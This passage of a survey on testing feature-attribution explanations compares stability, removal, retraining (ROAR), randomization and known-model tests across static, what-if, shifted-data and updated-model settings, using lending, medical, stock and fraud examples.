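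The age result serves as a check because the researchers created that shift themselves. For the ventilator model, all ten of the highest-scoring properties were summaries of repeated measurements, such as a minimum or a trend, rather than fixed traits like age. To see how much the change of patients mattered, the researchers tested the model on new patients' first day. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points instead of 12.4, so the day mattered far more.

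The second result needs careful interpretation because many patients' activity scores hardly changed during the first 24 hours, and Liu and colleagues note that staff may not have recorded the changes. The model may have lost accuracy partly because of how the hospital collected data, rather than because the patients' condition differed.

Another experiment used the same properties to find patients for whom a model was unreliable. The model's error rate was 22.4% overall, 3.7% in the group identified as safe, and 52.0% in the group identified as risky. A hospital could use the model only for the safe group.

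### Different questions about a stock forecast

Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava (2025), in *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)*, combine several explanation methods because people ask different questions about the same forecast. They used daily share prices of six companies from March 2023 to April 2024, and predicted 20 prices from the previous 80. Their models included MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, and Gemini, a general-purpose one. They describe three scenarios:

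- An **investor** asks which past prices led to a predicted fall in Google's shares, and what the forecast would be if the most influential price had been $100 lower.
- A **regulator** asks whether the model relies more on old prices than on recent ones, and whether it predicts the direction of prices reliably for every company.
- A **data scientist** compares the models' errors between companies, including when some prices are missing or replaced by zero.

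The investor's what-if question has the same problem as the loan perturbations. Google's shares cost roughly $100 to $160 at the time, so subtracting $100 from a single day's price creates a crash and recovery unlike anything in the data. Replacing prices with zeros is just as extreme, but a failed data feed can produce zeros, so the data scientist has a good reason to test them.

For SHAP, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a tree-based substitute for MOMENT and explained only the first of the 20 predicted days. They argue that the substitute is close enough because its average percentage error was 7.88% and MOMENT's was 8.06%. But these figures measure each model's error against the actual prices, not how closely the substitute matches MOMENT, and two equally accurate models can rely on different days.

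The comparison between companies uses the largest error in each forecast. If the errors are in dollars, they will tend to be larger for expensive shares. By early 2024 Meta's shares cost more than ten times as much as Pfizer's, so the same percentage error would be more than ten times as large in dollars for Meta.

### Should explanations stay the same over time?

A correct explanation can change even when the forecast stays the same. The sales model's first forecast was 6, with 8 from sales and −2 from the price. If sales are later 5 above average and the planned price is $4 below, the forecast is again 6, but 4 comes from sales and 2 from the price. So it is too strict to require, as the notes *Explainability for time series forecasting* propose, that an explanation stay the same unless the forecast changes drastically from one moment to the next. *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 methods to explain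 the change between predictions directly. Here, that would be a loss of 4 from sales and a gain of 4 from the price.

Explanations can also change when the model and its output are stable. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), this happened with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, whose attributions fluctuated rapidly between time steps. Integrated Gradients gave smoother results on the same data.

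Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, measure how erratic a series of explanations is. They take a feature's median SHAP value in each time window and predict it from earlier windows. With r for the prediction error divided by the typical spread of the values, their index is

1 − average of r² / (τ² + r²),

where τ sets how large an error must be to count heavily. An index of 1 means that the explanations developed exactly as predicted.

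Two classifiers, trained on the start of a synthetic stream and then kept fixed, had an AUC of at least 0.93 in all nine test windows. Their attributions for cases from stable periods hardly changed, but those for cases from unstable periods jumped whenever the data-generating process changed. Since the inputs had changed too, the jumps may accurately describe what the models did. The index also uses the spread over all nine windows, so a live monitor would need to estimate that spread from past data.

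A method can be consistent and still be wrong. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) proposes attributing forecasts to groups of features over stretches of time. When its researchers changed the reference data ten times for one case in each of four datasets, the method's attributions stayed similar, while those of Kernel SHAP varied the most. But Zhao and colleagues also tested GroupSegment-SHAP on artificial data in which two features mattered only around steps 9 and 17 of a 24-step history. It placed them at steps 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order, because its groups mixed the two features. TempShap placed them at steps 9.4 and 16.4.

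## How to test an attribution method in each setting

The GroupSegment-SHAP example shows that a test should check more than consistency. An explanation should stay the same when the model, the case and the reference data do, and it should change if the model begins to compute something different. A test should measure both properties, because a useless method can get a perfect score on either one alone.

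### Stability and sensitivity

Suppose the lender retrains its model and the weight on the interest rate rises from 1.5 to 3. For a borrower who pays 18% when the reference average is 12%, the correct attribution rises from 9 points to 18. A method that assigned 9 points to the interest rate for every borrower and every model would look perfectly stable through the retraining, but its attribution for this borrower would now be wrong. Patel warns that his own measurements show how far explanations move but not whether any of them is right.

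*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes testing for the opposite property by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones and comparing the explanations from before and after. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on gradients is the pair of weights, so it changes whenever they do. In a deep network, the researcher can randomize all the weights or one layer at a time. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. A related test compares the model's explanations with those of a second model trained on the same data with shuffled labels.

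Some popular methods fail because they do not depend on the model's parameters or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two of them, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which highlight the important parts of an image. Both had done well on other measures.

Passing the randomization test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its explanations would differ between the trained and the randomized model. Randomization is also a far larger change than routine retraining, so a method's explanations could change under randomization but stay the same when one weight rises from 1.5 to 1.6. To find out whether an explanation is right, a tester has to compare it with what the model does.

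### Removing the highest-ranked features

A removal test ranks the features by their attributions, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, and measures how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change more than it does when randomly chosen features are replaced. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by setting loan applicants' features to average values.

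*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses two scores for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the highest-ranked words are removed from the input. Sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its prediction when the input contains only those words. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was delicious" a 90% probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks "delicious" first. If the probability is 60% without that word and 85% with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.95, before an adjustment described below. The paper averages each score over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

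Deleting features creates inputs unlike any the model learned from, so the output may change because the input is unfamiliar and not because it lost information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the missing information accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points of lost accuracy.

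*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that accounts for this problem. The attributions must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input (agreement), and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way (validity). A removal test on an ordinary model checks only agreement, because the model wasn't trained on inputs with parts removed. Models that learned to work with missing inputs, such as some time-series foundation models, are easier to test.

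### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test case with the original model.
2. In both sets, replace the highest-ranked fraction of each case's features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
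5. Repeat this for several fractions and several training runs.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Because the new model was trained on altered cases, they are no longer outside its training distribution.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone. When they applied the procedure to three large photo datasets, basic methods such as Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

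The drawback of retraining is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating whether a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how it explains a particular model. Suppose the lender's model uses the interest rate and ignores the loan grade, which contains nearly the same information. A correct attribution ranks the interest rate first. When ROAR removes the rate and retrains, the new model learns to use the grade instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

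Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy will drop sharply once a whole group of redundant features is gone. That drop reveals the group, but it can't show which of its features the lender's model was using.

ROAR can also give a better score to an explanation that contains less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using an example with two independent yes-or-no features and an outcome that always equals feature 1. Their attribution method selects whichever feature the model relies on. When it selects feature 2, ROAR removes a feature unrelated to the outcome, and the new model can still predict perfectly. A method that always selects feature 1 gets the best possible score, even though its output doesn't depend on the model.

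They found the same problem with real photos. They blurred attribution maps without using the photo or the model, so the blurring could not add information about either. One kind of blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, although some of the differences were small. ROAD, a later variant of the test meant to avoid some of ROAR's problems, was just as susceptible to this problem.

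The reason seems to be the shape of the removed regions. With a blurred map, the test removes connected patches, which are harder for a new network to do without. On photos of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Loan data have no neighboring pixels, but correlated features could have a similar effect. If a ranking happens to put the interest rate, grade and installment together, the test removes every copy of the same information at once.

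### Text classifiers outside their domain

When a lender's applicants change, ROAR would replace the model the lender wants to test. Chrysostomou and Aletras left ROAR out of their study for a similar reason, because they wanted to know how well a fixed model's explanations work on unfamiliar text. They trained the language model BERT on one of six collections of reviews, then tested it on other reviews from that collection and on two other collections. For example, they used a model trained on Yelp's reviews of restaurants and other businesses to classify film reviews.

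They expected the explanations to become less faithful as the model became less accurate, but the faithfulness scores often rose. The table shows the comprehensiveness of DeepLift, an attribution method for neural networks, for the model trained on Yelp. The random baseline gives each word a random importance and is tested the same way.

| Test data | Model's F1 score | DeepLift | Random baseline | Difference |
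|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift beats the random baseline by 0.04 in all three cases. Its score is higher on film reviews than on the kind of review the model was trained for, but the baseline rises by the same amount, so the higher score doesn't show that DeepLift explains the model better on film reviews.

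The full results cover 60 comparisons (five attribution methods on 12 pairs of training and test data) and follow a similar pattern. Comprehensiveness was higher outside the training domain in 41 of them and sufficiency in 21, so the surprising rise is mainly in comprehensiveness. Once the random baseline is subtracted, comprehensiveness rises in only 21 of the 60 (calculated from published scores with two decimals). Some of these increases are substantial. For the model trained on SST, scaled attention's advantage over the random baseline grew from 0.20 to 0.31 on the longer IMDB reviews. Scaled attention multiplies a network's attention weights by their gradients.

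One possible reason for the rise is the way the researchers normalize the scores. They divide the fall in probability by the fall that an empty text would cause:

normalized comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(text without the words)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)].

The score here is the drop in probability when some words are removed, divided by the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty text. Suppose the empty text gets a probability of 0.50. If removing some words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.85, the score is 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22. If the model is less confident about an unfamiliar text, and removing words lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.65, the score is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40, even though the probability fell by the same amount.

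Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method outside the training domain only if it beats the random baseline, and trusting it more the larger its lead. This rules out several methods. For a model trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, the random baseline scored 0.27, plain attention 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25. Scaled attention scored 0.51, and it beat the baseline in every comparison.

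A random ranking is still an easy baseline to beat. A ranking based on a dictionary of emotional words would put "delicious" above "the" without using the model, and it would probably beat a random ranking too. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by adding a second control to their photo tests, a filter that finds the edges in a picture. A lender could use each feature's correlation with default in the same way, since it also doesn't depend on the model.

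### Later tests on language models

Researchers have since repeated and varied these tests, mostly on small models. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses the same setup and dataset pairs but reports the opposite pattern, with higher scores inside the training domain for every dataset except Yelp. A rise or fall in the raw score therefore does not reliably show how faithful explanations are on new data.

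Text also changes over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on six datasets and tested it on texts from the training period and two later periods. They divided each attribution method's score by that of the random baseline, so a result below 1 is worse than random. Scaled attention scored above 2.16 in every period of the Yelp data. The scores of other methods rose or fell, with no consistent relation to the model's accuracy.

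Zhao and colleagues also concluded that sufficiency is an untrustworthy measure. To check it, they trained a second classifier only on the words that an attribution method had selected, and compared its predictions with those of the original model. On later Yelp reviews, the two models agreed in about 80% of cases when the words came from DeepLift and 55% when they came from InputXGrad, a gradient method, even though DeepLift generally had the lower sufficiency. This conflict doesn't show which measure is wrong, because the check has the same weakness as ROAR: it relies on a newly trained model. It shows that the selected words contain enough information for some classifier, but the original model may have used other words.

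A tester can replace words with others that keep the text natural, instead of deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses language models to rewrite parts of a text. Conclusions were consistent across different rewriting models, but not across other ways of replacing words. The choice of replacement method mattered most when the model being explained was a general-purpose one not trained for the specific task. However, changing "delicious" to "awful" tests the contrast between the two words, which is slightly different from testing the effect of removing "delicious".

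*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) warns against using SHAP as the standard for judging other explanations, such as the reasons a language model gives in its own words, because SHAP also runs the model on unfamiliar combinations of words. In the paper's test on a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the words whose replacement changed the prediction did not always have the highest SHAP values.

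The explanation method may need updating when the data shift. Some methods describe a language model's internal activity with a learned dictionary of features, and *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) adapts that dictionary to new text. For one prompt, the old and adapted explainers used the same three features with identical activations, but the adapted one attributed more of the prediction "American" to them.

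In its tests, which of the two steps looked worth keeping depended on the measure. On the HaluEval dataset, the first step alone reduced the faithfulness gap to 0 but lowered a comprehensiveness score from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone raised that score to 0.85 but left a gap of 5.88.

### A fraud detector over time

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied a removal test to tabular data in both the shifted-data and updated-model settings. His model was an Isolation Forest, which flags transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. He trained it on the earliest 60% of a set of card transactions and divided the remainder into four successive periods. The distributions of most features had changed, but he detected no change in the relation between the features and fraud.

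ExIFFI, an attribution method made for such forests, ranked the 376 features for each transaction. Ozechi replaced the top five with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. He also trained updated models on all the data up to each period, and tested each one with both its own explanations and the old model's.

| Model and explanation | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
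|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, its own explanations | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Updated model, its own explanations | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Updated model, old model's explanations | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Updated model, random features | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For the updated models, features from the old explanations caused between 72% and 77% of the change that features from fresh ones did, and far more than random features. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not grow over the four periods. An old explanation was still informative after an update, but a bank that must describe its current model should compute a new one.

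The result for the old model is less clear. Its score fell by 9.1% before rounding, and Ozechi concludes that its explanations became less faithful. But the attributions also became more spread out, with the share of the top five features falling from 0.18 to 0.17. If the model depended on more features in later periods, removing the top five would change the score less even if the explanations were perfect. To check this, one could search for the five features whose removal changes the score most in each period, and compare that change with the one from removing the explanation's top five.

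Feature rankings hardly revealed the change, since their correlation between neighboring periods stayed above 0.8. But the model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same periods, which would have warned the bank. Ozechi argues that a bank can't detect a loss of faithfulness by monitoring how well its model detects fraud, which may be true in general but wasn't in this case. The study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one attribution method.

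### How much an explanation changes by itself

SHAP and LIME both use random sampling, so a second run gives slightly different numbers even if nothing has changed. A tester needs to know the size of this variation, called the noise floor, before interpreting a difference between two explanations.

Patel measured the noise between runs in his age-band experiment by running SHAP and LIME several times with different random seeds on the same fixed random forest. The table gives the typical change in the age attribution, divided by the typical difference between two runs on the original ages. A ratio below 1 means the change was smaller than the noise. The last column is LIME's local R², which measures how closely its simple linear model matches the forest near the person, where 1 is a perfect match.

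| Age bands | SHAP: change / noise | LIME: change / noise | LIME: local R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ages) | – | – | 0.545 |
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.544 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.543 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.544 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.544 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.544 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.545 |

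SHAP's changes exceeded its noise floor in all six cases, but LIME's exceeded its own in only two. A researcher who skipped this comparison would have reported six effects for LIME as well.

The local fit did not reveal any of these changes. With three bands of equal width, LIME's age attribution changed by more than three times its noise floor, while the median R² changed by only 0.001. This can happen because R² measures how closely the linear model matches the forest's outputs, and a line with a different slope can fit the altered outputs as well as the old line fit the original ones. LIME reports R² by default as its measure of quality, so users may take a steady value to mean that their explanations have not changed.

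LIME may have responded to a change even when the ratio is below 1. Patel compared original and altered ages under the same random seed, which cancels much of the noise, but measured the noise floor between different seeds. The ratio therefore shows what someone could detect from one ordinary run before the change and one after it. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging three runs before and three after the change would be enough to lift the ratio of 0.59 above 1, but the ratio of 0.06 would need almost 300 of each.

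SHAP's stronger response does not prove that it is the better method. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so any change in the prediction has to show up in them. LIME can absorb such a change in the constant term of its linear model. Consistent with this, the change in SHAP's age attribution correlated with the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME.

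After retraining, the lender needs a wider noise floor, because training on the same data with another random seed can by itself change the SHAP values, as Hwang and colleagues found. Running SHAP twice on one model would therefore underestimate the variation. The lender should retrain several times on the old data with different seeds, explain the same borrowers each time, and use the spread of their SHAP values as the noise floor.

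### Models with known answers

A removal test infers the right answer from the model's behavior. If researchers build the model themselves, they can know the answer in advance.

Many earlier tests took the outline of an object in a photo as the correct explanation. But a dog classifier may rely more on the face than on the tail, or may have learned to use the background. An attribution method that correctly highlighted the background would then get a low score. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, avoided this by setting by hand every weight of a small image network that detects simple patterns and combines them with logical rules, such as "pattern A and pattern B" or "pattern A or pattern B". They then traced each decision back through the rules to find which pixels had contributed to it.

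They then scored the methods separately on precision (the share of the highlighted contribution that was correct) and recall (the share of the true contribution that the method found):

| Method | Precision, pixels in favor | Recall, pixels in favor | Precision, pixels against | Recall, pixels against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

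Both methods were much less precise about pixels that counted against the predicted class, which a single overall score would have hidden. Guided Backpropagation did reasonably well here, even though it fails the randomization test. So a good score on one known model is no evidence that a method's explanations would change if the model did.

Even when a network is built by hand, researchers have to decide which explanation counts as correct. Brandt and colleagues give each input of an "and" rule full credit, but divide the credit for an "or" rule between its active inputs. With an all-zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each of two active inputs half the credit under either rule. A method that computed Shapley values perfectly would therefore lose points in this test for following a different convention. The experiment by Janzing and colleagues had a similar problem.

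Hand-built networks are also far simpler than the models people need to explain. Stefanowski says that benchmark data with known explanations are generally scarce, and cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanations that agreed closely with the model's predictions (high fidelity) still missed some features in the model's known rules.

Known models are especially useful for the updated-model setting, because a tester can change one weight and calculate how the attributions should respond. In the earlier example where f = 2a + b became f = 3a + b, the attribution of a should rise from 4 to 6 if the reference data stay fixed, and that of b should stay at 3. This tests sensitivity, because a method that always returns the same numbers will get a wrong. It also tests stability, because an erratic method will change the attribution of b.

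### Scores at single points in time

Stefanowski argues that existing measures suit the static setting because they assess basic properties at single points in time. He thinks the field lacks measures that follow explanations over longer periods and account for how changes in the data, the model and the explanations affect one another.

One standard measure is identity, which requires identical cases to receive identical explanations. This is sensible when the model and reference sample are fixed. If a lender applied it to the same borrower before and after retraining the model, every correct change in the explanation would count as an error.

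Testing at two times can also miss errors between them. For example, incremental permutation importance with a small α adjusts slowly to a sudden change. A test just before the change and another several thousand cases later could both give good scores, even though the explanation was badly out of date for hundreds of cases in between. It would be better to record the error after every case and report how long the explanation takes to recover.

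Some researchers have begun to evaluate explanations over time. The experiments with *iPFI* compared incremental and batch importance throughout a stream, and Ostrowski and colleagues' index scores a whole series of explanations. But that index measures only how predictable the attributions are, so a method that ignored the model could still get a perfect score. Stefanowski's criticism that measures over time are lacking therefore applies mainly to measures that also check whether the explanations are correct.

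### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the lender claims when it gives someone an explanation. Counterfactual advice is the simplest to test, because the lender can run its current model on the recommended input and see whether the advice still works. For attributions, the table lists a suitable test and a misleading one for each setting.

| Setting | Claim | What to hold fixed | Suitable test | Misleading test |
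|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | These features account for this prediction, compared with this reference sample | Model, case and reference rows | Measure the noise floor with repeated runs, then compare a removal test with random and model-free rankings | Stability alone, because a method that ignores the model can get a perfect score |
| What-if | Changing this input would change the prediction by this much | Model, and all inputs that the change would not affect in reality | Run the model on realistic altered cases and compare the result with the claim | Similarity between SHAP importance and lost accuracy, because they measure different things and unrelated lists can look alike |
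| Shifted-data | The explanations describe the old model as well on new data as they did on old data | Model, reference rows and the values that replace removed features | Repeat the removal test in each period and compare it with random rankings from the same period | Raw removal scores, which can rise for random rankings too, and ROAR, which replaces the model |
| Updated-model | The explanation changed because the model changed | Cases and reference rows | Explain the same cases with both models, and compare the difference with that between models retrained on the old data | Identity across the update, because a correct explanation may have to change, and LIME's local fit, which can stay the same when the attributions change |
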